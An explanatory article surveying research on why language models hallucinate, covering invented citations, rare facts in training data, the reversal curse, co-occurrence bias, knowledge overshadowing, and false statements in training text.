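*Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models* (Niimi, 2025) examines how many mentions a model needs to store a paper. Niimi asked GPT-4.1, without web access, for five papers on each of 20 computer science topics. Of the 100 references, 15 were completely correct, 68 matched a real paper but had wrong details, and 17 matched nothing. Accuracy rose with a paper's citation count, sharply from around 90 citations, and the model reproduced references nearly word for word only from about 1,200. A paper mentioned twice is no longer a singleton, but GPT-4.1 evidently needs far more mentions to store it. The sample is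 small, and citation counts only approximate mentions in the training text.

One invented reference in Niimi's paper combines authors, part of a title and a journal name from different real publications. We would expect this kind of error from a model that has learned the common pieces of references but not which ones belong together.

Model size has an effect too. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (Naser, 2026) checked 69,557 references from ten commercial models against three databases. The unverified share ranged from 11.4% for GPT-5-mini to 56.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5. In two pairs of related models, the larger one had the lower share: 11.4% for GPT-5-mini against 23.3% for GPT-5-nano, and 33.5% for Llama 4 Maverick against 49.4% for Llama 4 Scout. This fits the capacity explanation, although related models can also differ in their training. The rates are somewhat too high, since 8 of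 75 references that the method had rejected turned out to be real.

All ten models Naser tested did worse when he asked for recent references than for foundational ones, by 19 percentage points overall. Recent papers have had less time to gather mentions. Naser also summarises an earlier study by Linardon and colleagues that found a similar pattern by subject. In that study, GPT-4o invented 6% of its references on major depression and 28 to 29% on less familiar disorders.

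Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) estimate in *LLM hallucinations in the wild* that 2025 papers on arXiv, bioRxiv, PubMed Central and SSRN, a repository for social science and law, contain 146,932 invented references. They checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers for titles that do not exist. Some real titles always fail such a check, so they subtracted the failure rate from before ChatGPT. By August 2025, the remaining failure rate was 1.9% on SSRN and between 0.2% and 0.4% on the other three. These rates are far lower than Naser's because most references do not come from a language model and authors catch some of the invented ones.

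When an invented reference named a real researcher, that person had on average 68.8% more publications than the researchers in comparable genuine references. A model is most likely to reproduce names that appear often, whether or not the title beside them exists.

Capacity is unlikely to be the whole explanation. According to *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026), 3 to 13% of the web addresses that models cited did not exist, even though the models had real search results to draw on. *ResearchMath-14K* (2026), a paper on a collection of research-level mathematics problems, compares DeepSeek, Kimi and Qwen models from 2025 with their successors from 2026. Without internet access, the newer models cited far more sources and invented more references per answer in every comparison, even where the share of invented references did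 not rise. The researchers conjecture that post-training with search tools rewarded these models for citing sources, and that they keep doing so when they cannot search.

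## How well does a fact's rarity predict errors in real models?

The singleton rate gives a minimum error rate for a whole set of questions, but it can't show which questions a model will get wrong. It also leaves out mistakes about facts that the training text contains. To study those mistakes, researchers measure how common each fact is and compare models' accuracy on common and rare facts. Most of these tests count abstentions as wrong answers, so their error rates can overstate hallucination.

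### Counting the documents behind an answer

Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, counted the pretraining documents relevant to each question. For a question about the city where Dante was born, they searched for documents that mention both Dante and Florence. They studied models whose training text is public, including BLOOM, which has 176 billion weights. On TriviaQA, a large set of trivia questions, BLOOM's accuracy was 25% on questions with about 10 relevant documents and above 55% on those with about 10,000.

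A document that mentions both names may still not state the fact. Kandpal and colleagues read one relevant document for each of 300 questions and found that 33% contained enough information to answer the question, and another 27% contained some. So ten relevant documents may include only about three that give the answer. The pairing still matters, because among questions whose two names appeared together in fewer than five documents, the number of documents mentioning just one of them did not correlate with accuracy.

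Two checks suggest that questions about rare facts are not harder in themselves. Human annotators who could read the background text were most accurate on the questions with the fewest relevant documents. GPT-Neo models showed the same trend when given the Wikipedia paragraph containing the answer.

Kandpal and colleagues also tested whether relevant documents cause higher accuracy. They trained a model with 4.8 billion weights on a web corpus called C4, then removed the documents relevant to a sample of questions, about 30% of the corpus, and trained a second model on the rest. Accuracy fell sharply on questions that had had many relevant documents. It barely changed on questions with few, because both models got most of those wrong. The second model also trained for 30% fewer steps, which may explain a small part of the drop.

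### What larger models gained

Searching terabytes of text takes a lot of computing, and many developers do not release their training data. *When Not to Trust Language Models* (Mallen, Asai and colleagues, 2022) instead used the monthly views of a subject's Wikipedia page as a proxy for how often the subject is discussed on the web. Its dataset, PopQA, has 14,000 questions covering 16 kinds of relation, such as a film's director or a person's occupation. Models' accuracy rose with the subject's popularity for almost every relation.

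Larger models outperformed smaller ones mainly on popular subjects. On the 4,000 least popular questions, GPT-Neo 6B scored 15%, GPT-Neo 20B 16% and the much larger GPT-3 19%. Mallen and colleagues concluded that larger models reliably store less popular facts than smaller models do, but still not the rarest ones.

Kandpal and colleagues found that larger models did better on rare facts, but that accuracy rose slowly with size. On questions with fewer than 100 relevant documents, BLOOM's accuracy rose linearly with the logarithm of its size. Extending that line, they estimated that a model would need more than 10^18 weights to match human accuracy. This estimate is loose, and the paper's introduction gives 10^15 as the size needed for competitive accuracy on rare facts. They argued that more training text would help little, because the same facts tend to be rare in every corpus they examined.

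### Exact counts in open models

Researchers can now check these results on models with fully open training data. In *LUMOS*, Ye, Kim and colleagues (2026) searched for the names of people, places and other entities in the whole pretraining corpus of OLMo 2, a model family from the Allen Institute for AI. They then wrote four-option questions about entities mentioned very often and entities mentioned exactly once.

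| OLMo 2 model | Frequent entities | Entities mentioned once |
|---|---|---|
| 7 billion weights | 86.5% | 53.6% |
| 13 billion | 87.7% | 60.9% |
| 32 billion | 92.2% | 68.2% |

Facts about the second group are singletons in nearly the strict sense, although a search for exact names misses nicknames and paraphrases. The idealised learner in Kalai and colleagues' theory answers every singleton correctly, but the largest OLMo 2 model answered only 68% correctly. It probably recalls even fewer, because the answer options help it guess. On questions about events after its training, which it could not have memorised, the same model chose correctly about 44% of the time.

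In *NanoKnow*, Gu, Jedidi and Lin (2026) ran a similar test on nanochat, a family of small models trained entirely on an open collection of 97 million educational web pages. They counted a question as supported only if another language model confirmed that some page answered it. Without any reference text, models with about 2 billion weights were more than twice as accurate when the answer appeared in more than 50 pages as when it appeared in one to five. The best of these models still answered only 25% of the supported questions from Natural Questions, a set of real Google searches. Models with 561 million weights scored below 1% and did no better on more frequent answers, so repetition seems to help only above a minimum model size.

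### Missing facts and unreachable facts

A model may get a rare fact wrong because its weights don't store the fact, or because they store it but the question fails to bring it out. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) separated these cases by testing 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia.

The researchers first tested whether a model had stored each fact. In one task, the model received the Wikipedia passage up to the point where the answer appeared and had to complete it. In the other, it had to answer a question placed at the end of the same passage. A fact counted as stored if the model passed either task more than half the time. The researchers then asked four questions without the passage. Two followed the order of the original sentence, and two reversed it by giving the answer and asking for the subject. A fact counted as recalled only if the model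 passed all four.

GPT-5 and Gemini-3-Pro, among the strongest models when the paper came out in February 2026, had stored 95 to 98% of the facts. When they answered without writing out any reasoning first, they failed to recall 26 to 34% of them. Smaller models more often had not stored the fact. Google's Gemma 3 lacked 85% of the facts at 1 billion weights and 23% at 27 billion.

Popularity mattered much more for recall than for storage. Gemini-3-Pro had stored 99.5% of facts from the most viewed fifth of pages and 94.5% from the least viewed fifth. It recalled 84.6% of the stored facts from the most viewed pages and 63.3% of those from the least viewed. Multiplying the two rates shows that it could produce about 84% of the popular facts and 60% of the rare ones. If it had recalled stored rare facts as reliably as popular ones, the gap would have been about 4 percentage points instead of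 24.

The scoring makes the gap between storage and recall look larger, because a fact needs one pass out of two to count as stored but four out of four to count as recalled. A model that passed each of the four questions 95% of the time, independently, would pass all of them for only 81% of facts. But the scoring doesn't explain the whole gap, since GPT-5 recalled only 82.9% of its stored facts even when the questions followed the original order.

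The passage may also have helped models guess facts they had not stored, although Calderon and colleagues selected answers they judged hard to guess. When models trained to reason wrote out their reasoning before answering, they recovered 40 to 65% of the facts they had stored but not recalled, and only 5 to 20% of those they had not stored. This supports the distinction between stored and unstored facts, because we would not expect so large a difference if the passage had merely made guessing easier.

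These results make the earlier forecasts about size look too pessimistic for facts of the kind found on Wikipedia. They are also plausible given how much a model can store. A 2024 paper from *Physics of Language Models*, a series of controlled experiments by Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li, estimates that a model can store about two bits of knowledge per weight. By that estimate, 7 billion weights could hold more than English Wikipedia and textbooks combined. But the results provide little evidence about facts that never reached Wikipedia, such as most people's birthdays.

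### Why one wording is not enough

An earlier paper in the series explains how a model can store a fact and still fail to answer a question about it. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) invented 100,000 people and wrote a six-sentence biography of each, giving a birth date, birth city, university, subject of study, employer and city of work. They pretrained a small GPT-2 model from scratch on all the biographies, fine-tuned it on questions and answers about half of the people, then tested it on questions about the other half.

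After 540 passes through the text, the model could predict the first token of each detail in a biography more than 99% of the time. Whether it could answer questions depended on how the text varied.

| Text about each person | Accuracy on new people's questions |
|---|---|
| One biography, sentences in a fixed order | 9.7% |
| Five differently worded biographies, fixed order | 41% |
| One wording, sentences in five random orders | 70% |
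| Five differently worded biographies, random orders | 96.6% |

With a single biography per person, the employer always came after the birth date, birth city, university and subject of study. The model could lower its loss by predicting the employer from all those earlier words, without linking it to the person's name. But a question such as "Which company did Anya Briar Forger work for?" supplies only the name. Allen-Zhu and Li trained a simple classifier to read the network's internal state partway through a biography. With a single fixed biography, the classifier could identify the employer only about 2% of the time until just before the employer appeared. With five varied biographies, it succeeded almost every time right after the name. Consistent with this explanation, the model did better on birth dates, which always followed the name directly, and answered 33% of those questions correctly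 even from a single biography.

The experiment separates how often a fact is repeated from how many ways it is worded, which document counts combine. Hundreds of passes over one wording barely helped, but a fact that appears in a thousand documents usually appears in many wordings. Rarity may therefore predict errors partly because rare facts are worded in fewer ways.

Unlike this small model, real models train on web text, which contains many varied descriptions of famous people. When Allen-Zhu and Li varied the biographies of only some people, accuracy also rose for the rest, so this variety may teach a model to attach facts to names in general. That could explain why Calderon and colleagues found no significant difference between questions worded like the Wikipedia text and questions in more natural wording.

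### The reversal curse

Paraphrasing a fact does not help a model recall it in reverse if every paraphrase states it in the same direction. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, fine-tuned GPT-3 on invented facts such as "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne", with 30 paraphrases of each. When a question gave the description, as these training sentences did, the model named the right person 96.7% of the time. When the question gave the name and asked for the description, accuracy was 0.1%. For facts trained with the name first, accuracy was 50% in the same direction and 0% in reverse, where the model gave the correct name no more probability than a random one.

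The failure also appeared, although less completely, in a model trained on real text. In tests by Berglund and colleagues, GPT-4 correctly named a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but when given the parent's name, it identified the celebrity only 33% of the time. For example, it correctly answered that Tom Cruise's mother is Mary Lee Pfeiffer but couldn't name her son. GPT-4's developers may have trained it to withhold personal information, which would lower the second figure, but Llama-1 base models without such training showed the same pattern. Models can easily infer "B is A" when the prompt contains "A is B", so the problem lies in what they learn from training text.

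Allen-Zhu and Li independently found the same failure in models trained from scratch. In their 2023 paper on knowledge manipulation, models trained on biographies that gave the name first could almost never identify a person from their details, whatever the model's size or training method, unless the training text also gave the details before the name.

The explanation in *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) starts from next-token prediction. A sentence that puts A before B trains the model to predict B from A. Nothing in that sentence trains it to predict A from B. Several experiments support this by changing the objective or the data:

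- In *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023), GLM, a model family trained to fill in blanks using the text on both sides, reached about 80% on a reversal test where Llama scored 0%.
- Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, trained models on every text both forwards and backwards, keeping names intact. These models did far better on reversal tasks than standard models trained with the same amount of computation.
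- *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) overcame the curse in ordinary left-to-right models by adding a special kind of example to the training data, so the architecture itself does not rule out reversal.

Models that pass reversal tests may still store the two directions of a fact separately. *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) compared training methods that fix the reversal curse and found signs of this separate storage. Each method worked only when training required the model to predict the missing name.

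This is another way rarity can cause errors. Suppose that each mention of a fact is equally likely to put either name first. A fact mentioned once always appears in only one order, while a fact mentioned five times does so only about 6% of the time. The reversal curse therefore mostly spares popular facts, which may be why GPT-5 showed a gap of only 9 points between original and reversed questions.

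Calderon and colleagues argue that the reversal curse is a failure of recall, because models did no worse on reversed questions than on the originals when they could pick from several options. But the options include the missing name, so a model could also answer correctly with only the original direction in its weights, by starting from each name and checking whether the stored fact matches the question.

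### How much rarity leaves unexplained

Across many questions, accuracy falls steadily as facts become rarer, but rarity only weakly predicts whether a model will answer a given question correctly. In PopQA, the correlation between the popularity of a question's subject and whether the model answered correctly was about 0.4 for GPT-3 and 0.1 for the smallest GPT-Neo model. A correlation of 0.4 accounts for 16% of the variation in correctness.

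That figure partly reflects how variable right-or-wrong outcomes are. If a model answers half of the questions with 25% accuracy and the other half with 55%, knowing which half a question belongs to explains only 9% of the variation, even though the second half has more than twice as many correct answers. Averaging over many answers gives a better idea of how much rarity matters.

In *Predictable Confabulations*, Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026) asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics. They scored each list for accuracy and relevance, and estimated how common each topic is in training text from the number of published works on it. Among the 16 models of known size, which ranged from 1 billion to 405 billion weights, size explained 42% of the variation in scores and topic frequency explained another 18%. Part of the remaining 40% comes from training, since scores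 for models of the same size differed by up to 0.23 on a scale from 0 to 1.

Even very large models did worse on rarer topics. DeepSeek V4 Pro, with 1.6 trillion weights, scored 0.90 on climate change, which has about 1.2 million published works, and 0.43 on preventing school dropout in rural areas, which has 32. These results are correlational, and the number of published works only approximates how often a topic appears in the training text. Smith also co-founded the service that checked the references, but the other authors compared its results with human judgements, and it never classified a fake reference as real.

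Some errors that a fact's rarity doesn't predict depend on which name the question uses. In *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, Nishida, Shikoda and colleagues (2026) asked 13 models the same questions using different names for the same subject. Pythia-12B, a model with open training data, correctly gave David Guetta's occupation as DJ, but answered "actor" when the question used his pseudonym, Jack Back. In a preliminary test, it answered correctly under only one of the two names in 23.7% of question pairs. The models handled changes in spelling or accents well and did worst with aliases and abbreviations.

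Shared names could also create a false link between rarity and error if obscure people share their names more often. Nishida and colleagues excluded shared names and still found that accuracy rose with how often the training text mentioned a subject. When they held constant how often the particular name appeared, the correlation between accuracy and total mentions of the subject was only 0.06 to 0.20. Total mentions therefore explained at most 4% of the remaining variation in accuracy, though this figure covers only what they add to the count for the name itself.

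How well popularity predicts accuracy also depends on the kind of question. In PopQA, accuracy on questions about a subject's country was high and showed no trend with popularity, because a model can often guess the country from the subject's name. Questions about directors and authors offer fewer clues, and accuracy on them depended strongly on popularity. For relations with few possible answers, Mallen and colleagues found that models often gave the most common one, such as red for a question about colour. Such a guess can be right or wrong however popular the subject is.

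## Why does a wrong answer win when the right one was in the training text?

A language model gives every possible continuation a probability, and those probabilities depend heavily on which words appeared together in its training text. A wrong answer can therefore get a higher probability than the right one if it is more strongly associated with the words in the question. This can happen even if the training text contains the right answer and no false statements.

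### An invented capital

Velland is an invented country whose capital is the small town of Harn. People write far more about its largest city, Port Sella. In this example, the training text contains 1,000 passages that mention Velland and one of the two places.

| | Port Sella | Harn |
|---|---|---|
| Passages that mention it with Velland | 900 | 100 |
| Of these, passages with the word "capital" | 45 (5%) | 60 (60%) |

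The 45 passages are true, because they call Port Sella the country's commercial capital.

When a user asks for the capital of Velland, the country's name favours Port Sella over Harn by 9 to 1. The word "capital" favours Harn by 12 to 1, because it appears in 60% of the passages about Harn and 5% of those about Port Sella. Together these give odds of 12 to 9 for Harn, a probability of 57%. But if the model has learned the link between "capital" and Harn only half as strongly, at 6 to 1, the odds become 6 to 9 and Harn's probability falls to 40%. Greedy decoding then always answers Port Sella.

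Sun, Gai and colleagues (2025), in *Why and How LLMs Hallucinate*, offer a reason a model might learn the second link too weakly. In a simplified transformer, they prove a limit on how strongly training can adjust the link between a set of words and the next token. The limit is proportional to how often the words occur, multiplied by the gap between the model's prediction and the true frequency. "Velland" occurs in 1,000 passages, but "Velland" with "capital" occurs in only 105. For the same gap, the limit for the pair is about a tenth of the limit for "Velland" alone, so the model may learn the pair's link more slowly.

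Extra words in the question can also change the answer. Suppose "harbour" appears in 40% of the Port Sella passages and 10% of the Harn ones, and a user asks for the capital of Velland, the country with the famous harbour. A model that treats the three clues as independent would multiply the odds of Port Sella over Harn by 4 because of that word. It would then give Harn only 25%, even if it had learned every link at full strength.

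### Co-occurrence bias

Kang and Choi (2023), in *Impact of Co-occurrence on Factual Knowledge of Large Language Models*, looked for this pattern in real models. They used GPT-Neo and GPT-J, with 125 million to 6 billion weights, because the models' 800 gigabytes of training text are public. The models had to complete sentences such as "The capital of Canada is", drawn from a test with 41 kinds of relation. For each fact, they counted the training documents that mention both the subject and the answer, including documents that don't state the fact.

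The models were less accurate when the right answer appeared in a smaller share of the documents that mention the subject. Kang and Choi also tried a rule that always picks the candidate sharing the most documents with the subject. When they limited the candidates to answers of the right type, this rule got about 60% of the facts right, as many as GPT-J, even though it ignores what the question asks about the subject.

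GPT-J's mistakes also often matched how frequently words appeared together in the training text. It named Google as the owner of Bell Labs, which appears with Google in 5,167 documents and with the right answer, Nokia, in 1,744. In 38% of its errors, the wrong answer appeared with the subject more often than the right one did. That share rose to 95% for the facts whose answers were rarest beside their subjects, but this rise is partly automatic, because if the right answer almost never appears with the subject, nearly any other plausible word appears with it more often. The size of the gap is stronger evidence. For those rarest facts, the right answer appeared in about 1% of the subject's documents, and the answer GPT-J gave appeared in 26% on average.

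Fine-tuning on some of the facts raised accuracy, but the link with the counts remained. The link also appeared in larger models, including GPT-4, although Kang and Choi had to use the same public text as a stand-in for GPT-4's unknown training data.

These results are correlations. Text tends to mention a subject and an answer together because the fact is true, and facts that many documents mention may be easier for other reasons. Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2022) estimated the causal effect of such counts without retraining any model in *Measuring Causal Effects of Data Statistics on Language Model's 'Factual' Predictions*, and concluded that the counts influence predictions. Such an estimate could be wrong if it leaves out something else that affects both the counts and the answers.

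This type of error mostly affects well-known subjects. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) distinguishes wrong answers based on the model's associations with the subject from other wrong answers. For the most popular subjects, 52% of Llama 3 8B's answers were correct, 14% were association-driven errors and 34% were other errors. For the least popular, the figures were 5%, 1% and 94%. A model has few associations with an obscure subject to mislead it. This pattern is compatible with Kang and Choi's result, because a famous subject can have rarely mentioned details.

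### Knowledge overshadowing

The parts of a question can also compete to determine the answer. A model asked to name female researchers in deep learning may offer Yoshua Bengio, who is a man. *Knowledge Overshadowing Causes Amalgamated Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2024) calls this knowledge overshadowing. One condition, "deep learning", determines the answer almost alone, as if "female" were not in the question. The wrong answer combines two facts, that Bengio is a deep learning researcher and that some deep learning researchers are women.

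When asked for outstanding female AI scientists, OLMo, a model with public training data, included two men, Bengio and Yann LeCun. A count of its training data found 431 mentions of male AI scientists and none of female ones.

To test whether the imbalance causes the errors, they fine-tuned five models on invented facts in chosen proportions. In one task, the model learned dates for made-up events, and one kind of event had 10, 25, 50 or 100 times as many examples as the other. In another, the rarer questions contained "not". They also ran a version with random tokens in place of words. They divided the rate at which rare questions got the popular answer by the rate at which popular questions got the correct answer.

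| Task | Model | 10:1 | 25:1 | 50:1 | 100:1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dates of events | Llama 2 7B | 45.7% | 50.4% | 58.8% | 70.5% |
| Dates of events | Pythia 410M | 16.5% | 19.4% | 21.6% | 26.3% |
| Questions with "not" | Llama 2 7B | 72.7% | 76.8% | 81.5% | 83.0% |
| Random tokens | Pythia 2.8B | 63.4% | 85.1% | 87.0% | 92.7% |
| Random tokens | Pythia 160M | 46.6% | 74.2% | 92.6% | 95.8% |

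The rate rose with the imbalance in every row. Since the researchers set the proportions themselves, this is evidence that imbalance causes the errors, at least in fine-tuning.

A follow-up by much the same team proposes a formula. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing*, trained models from scratch on random tokens and varied three quantities one at a time. Relative popularity, $P$, is the number of popular examples divided by the number of rare ones. Relative length, $L$, measures how little of the question sets the rare case apart. In "A famous singer in North Korea is", which one model completed with the politician Kim Jong Un, "singer" is one token and the rest is six, so $L$ is 7. The third quantity, $S$, is the size of the model. The hallucination rate $R$, measured as before, fitted

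$$R(P) = \alpha \log\frac{P}{P_c}, \qquad R(L) = \beta \log\frac{L}{L_c}, \qquad R(S) = \gamma \log\frac{S}{S_c}$$

where the other symbols are constants estimated from the data. Because of the logarithm, raising the imbalance from 10:1 to 100:1 adds as much to the rate as raising it from 1:1 to 10:1 would. The formula can only hold over a limited range, since it eventually gives rates above 100%.

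Zhang and colleagues used the constants from random tokens to predict how often models fine-tuned on invented facts would err. On average, the predictions were off by 8.0% of the actual rate. The 2024 results fit the formula less closely. For Llama 2 on dates, a straight line between the first and last figures, plotted against the logarithm of the ratio, would give 55.6% at 25:1 and 63.0% at 50:1. The measured rates were about 4 to 5 points lower.

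Model size has the weakest support in the 2024 data. Averaged over the four random-token imbalances, the rate was 77.3% for Pythia 160M, about 78.5% for the next three sizes, and 82.1% for Pythia 2.8B, which is 17 times larger than the 160M model. Zhang and colleagues suggest that larger models generalise better and so apply the popular pattern more widely. This is consistent with the finding that larger models recall more facts, because the formula covers only pairs of questions that share most of their wording.

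Researchers cannot vary the training data of commercial models, but they can lengthen the question. Asked how likely a dead cat placed in Schrödinger's box was to be alive when the box was opened, GPT-4o answered 0%. With a full description of the apparatus added and the word "dead" unchanged, it answered 50%, the usual answer to the famous thought experiment.

None of these experiments tests whether the model had stored the rarer answer. A model that never learned it would also give the popular one, because the two questions share most of their words.

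### Tracing an answer to words in the prompt

Sun and colleagues generalise the idea to any set of words. A subsequence is some of the tokens of a text in their original order, with gaps allowed. The association between a subsequence $\tilde s$ in the input and a piece of output $\tilde o$ is

$$\Psi(\tilde o, \tilde s) = \log \frac{P(\tilde o \mid \tilde s \text{ in the input})}{P(\tilde o)}$$

If a name appears in 1% of all outputs but in 20% of those whose input mentions a certain film, the association is ln 20, or about 3. If the subsequences act independently, the log-probability of an output is its baseline log-probability plus the sum of its associations with everything in the input. The Velland calculation is equivalent, but it multiplies odds instead of adding logarithms. Independence is a strong assumption, since words such as "New" and "York" do not act separately.

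Sun and colleagues give the example of a singer born in New York whose name begins with "El". The intended answer is Elvis Crespo, but the model may write Elton John, who is English. When they added that the singer never watched *The Lion King*, OLMo became more likely to answer Elton John because he composed songs for the film, although the added sentence gives no reason to choose him.

To find which words trigger a given hallucination, their method works in three steps:

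1. It replaces random tokens of the prompt with tokens the model represents similarly, such as "Robert" for "Raymond", to make 512 variants.
2. It runs the model on the variants and checks how often the hallucination appears when a given subsequence has survived.
3. It starts from single tokens, keeps the 20 with the strongest association, adds one more token to each, and repeats.

To test whether the triggers produced the same false statements in unrelated text, the researchers kept half of each prompt and replaced the rest with random tokens or text from other language models. With Llama 70B, the triggers reproduced the hallucination 46.5% of the time, compared with 19.8% for the best existing method of scoring word importance. With OLMo 7B, the figures were 42.5% and 27.5%.

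When asked to summarise a paper from its web address, GPT-4o described a different one, "Adam: A Method for Stochastic Optimization". Fragments of the address triggered the error, including the digits "141", which also begin the Adam paper's number on that site. GPT-4o still named Adam when a sentence about a cat jumping over the moon replaced everything in the request except those fragments.

These tests show that particular words in a prompt cause particular false answers. To find out where the associations come from, Sun and colleagues examined OLMo's training text, about 400 million documents. For each trigger, they calculated the share of documents containing it that also contained the false output, and compared this with how reliably the trigger produced that output. The correlation was 0.72. They did not retrain the model, so this part of the evidence is correlational.

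### Stored answers that lose

If competition explains these errors, the right answer should often be in the model's weights. *On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026) tests this by supplying the first token of the right answer and letting the model finish. For answers several tokens long, this corrected between a fifth and a half of each tested model's errors on English questions. Random, incorrect and generic openings did not help. A correct first token gives away part of the answer, so a model could sometimes guess the rest. But models continued a correct opening more confidently than a wrong one of the same type and prior probability, which suggests that they had stored more than they produced.

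Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, wrote 2,925 questions that each give a description fitting two similar scientists, then add one fact that rules out one of them. They also tested the necessary facts in separate questions. Across eight configurations of GPT, Gemini, Claude and DeepSeek models, without web access, error rates ranged from 2.5% to 37.2%. In many cases, the model chose the wrong scientist even though it had answered the separate questions about each one correctly.

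Hu and colleagues attribute these errors to frequent associations outweighing the decisive fact. Their theorem reaches that conclusion by assuming that the prompt does not change the relative plausibility of the two candidates, so the decisive fact has little effect. They note that this assumption fits candidates that rarely appear together in the training text. A model that has seen the two together and learned which matters in which context may avoid the error by using the prompt to choose between them.

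### Famous wrong options

The largest test of popularity uses multiple-choice questions. In *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options*, Abdallah, Ali and colleagues (2026) kept each question and its right answer fixed and changed only the wrong options. They measured popularity by Wikipedia page views. In the hardest version, all three wrong options were more popular than the right answer.

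| Model | Random wrong options | More famous | Less famous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 65.1% | 58.7% | 67.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 62.8% | 55.4% | 64.6% |
| Llama 3 8B | 44.9% | 45.5% | 44.9% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 41.0% | 42.0% | 41.8% |

Famous wrong options lowered the accuracy of the two commercial models, both from 2025, by 6 to 7 points and made no clear difference to the two small models. Abdallah and colleagues suggest that a globally famous name with no connection to the question may be easier to rule out than an obscure but relevant one.

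Their headline figures are less informative. They report that 99.8% of errors on questions the models could answer without options went to a more famous option, but in the hardest version every wrong option is more famous. The design also guarantees a negative correlation between being right and choosing a famous option. The changes in accuracy are better evidence because the design doesn't determine them. They are modest in these four models, which suggests that fame alone has a fairly weak effect.

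### One mechanism or several?

*When the Wrong Key Wins* (Tong, Bai and colleagues, 2026) combines these effects in one formula. The odds of the right answer against the wrong one depend on the product of two ratios. The first compares how common each association is in the training text, and the second compares how strongly the question's words go with each. These correspond to the 9 to 1 and the 12 to 1 in the Velland example. A famous name has an advantage in the first ratio. Overshadowing occurs when the model gives too little weight to a clue in the second.

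To test the first ratio, the researchers continued training the last four layers of three existing models on text about 50 pairs of fictional people. The two people in each pair shared several facts, and the researchers varied how much more often the text linked one shared fact to one person than to the other. The more uneven the exposure, the more the fact later shifted the model towards that person. At the most uneven setting, the shift multiplied the relative odds by about 1.8 per token in Ministral 3 but only about 1.07 in Llama 3.2.

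Strong associations do not distinguish wrong answers from correct ones, however. When Tong and colleagues blanked out one keyword in the scientist questions, the balance between the candidates shifted about as much for correct answers as for wrong ones. But pairs of keywords favoured opposite candidates more often when the model was wrong (19.3% of pairs) than when it was right (13.7%).

With greedy decoding, a model always outputs the continuation with the highest score, so any wrong answer can be described as one whose associations outweighed the right one's. Sun and colleagues fit rare facts, the reversal curse and outdated training text into their framework, but this doesn't prove that the three share a mechanism. Two narrower claims can be tested. One is that a few words account for most of the association weight, as the tracing results indicate, and the other is that their weight comes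 from frequencies in the training text. Experiments that change the data support the second claim for invented facts, but for facts learned from ordinary web text the evidence is still correlational.

*Co-occurrence is not Factual Association in Language Models* (2024) gives some evidence that transformers store two kinds of knowledge, co-occurrence statistics and true factual associations, in different layers. If so, a wrong answer could win because a frequent fact beats a rarer one of the same kind, or because mere co-occurrence beats a fact that the model has properly learned.

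## What do errors, contradictions and outdated text in the training data cause?

A model can give a wrong answer even if its training text contains no false statements, but real training text contains many. Some pages are wrong, some contradict one another, and some are out of date. These flaws are a natural explanation for hallucination, and researchers have tested this explanation by deliberately adding faulty text to training data.

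### False statements

Cross-entropy training pushes a model's probabilities towards the frequencies in its training text, so a model that fits the text well also learns its falsehoods. If 30 of 100 pages that date a battle give the same wrong year, training favours a model that gives that year in 30% of its sampled answers. A misconception that people repeat more often than they correct becomes the most probable answer.

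*HalluLens* (2025), a hallucination benchmark, would not count a false answer as a hallucination if part of the training data supports it. But the model still presents a false statement as fact, and a user can't tell where it came from.

Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2025), in *Layer of Truth*, measured how the amount of false text in training data affects a model's answers. They continued the pretraining of four Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 to 7 billion weights, on text about 52 well-known facts. Some passages gave the right answer and others gave a plausible wrong one, such as "ball" for the object that hockey players hit. The passages imitated news reports, forum posts, encyclopedia entries and other kinds of text.

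| Share of passages with the wrong answer | Responses that gave the wrong answer |
|---|---|
| 10% | 5–9% |
| 50% | 27–33% |
| 90% or 100% | over 55%, up to about 64% |

The share of unclear responses stayed at roughly 25 to 35%, so the false text mostly replaced right answers with wrong ones. Wrong answers were still in the minority when the added text was half true and half false, possibly because the models already knew the facts. The percentages of false text apply to a small added corpus about these facts alone, so they don't show how much false text would have the same effect in a full pretraining run.

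Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, used real misinformation from the Australian bushfires of 2019–20. Facebook users had posted that police in New South Wales had arrested more than 180 people for arson. The police had reported legal action against 183 people, and had charged 24 over fires allegedly lit on purpose. Tian and Rizoiu trained a Qwen3.5 model on 256,000 tokens, of which about 4,500 (1.76%) came from the false posts. For comparison, they trained other copies on corrected posts or on neutral text.

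The models then answered requests for summaries, opinions and briefings about the fires. False claims of arrests for arson appeared in 15 of 36 answers from the models trained on the false posts, and 13 of those 15 answers were to prompts that never mentioned arson. The claims appeared in 3 of 36 answers from the models trained on the corrected posts and 1 of 36 from those trained on the neutral text.

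Only seven of those 15 answers gave the number 183, and the rest gave other numbers, such as 133 or 13. The models had learned the false story without reliably learning its details, so an answer could combine a falsehood from the training data with a number that the posts never gave for it. In a further experiment, Tian and Rizoiu varied the number and the wording separately. Passages that described arrests for arson led models to repeat that claim in 58% of responses, even when the passages contained the correct number, 24. Passages that contained the wrong number but correctly described charges never led models to claim that there had been arrests for arson.

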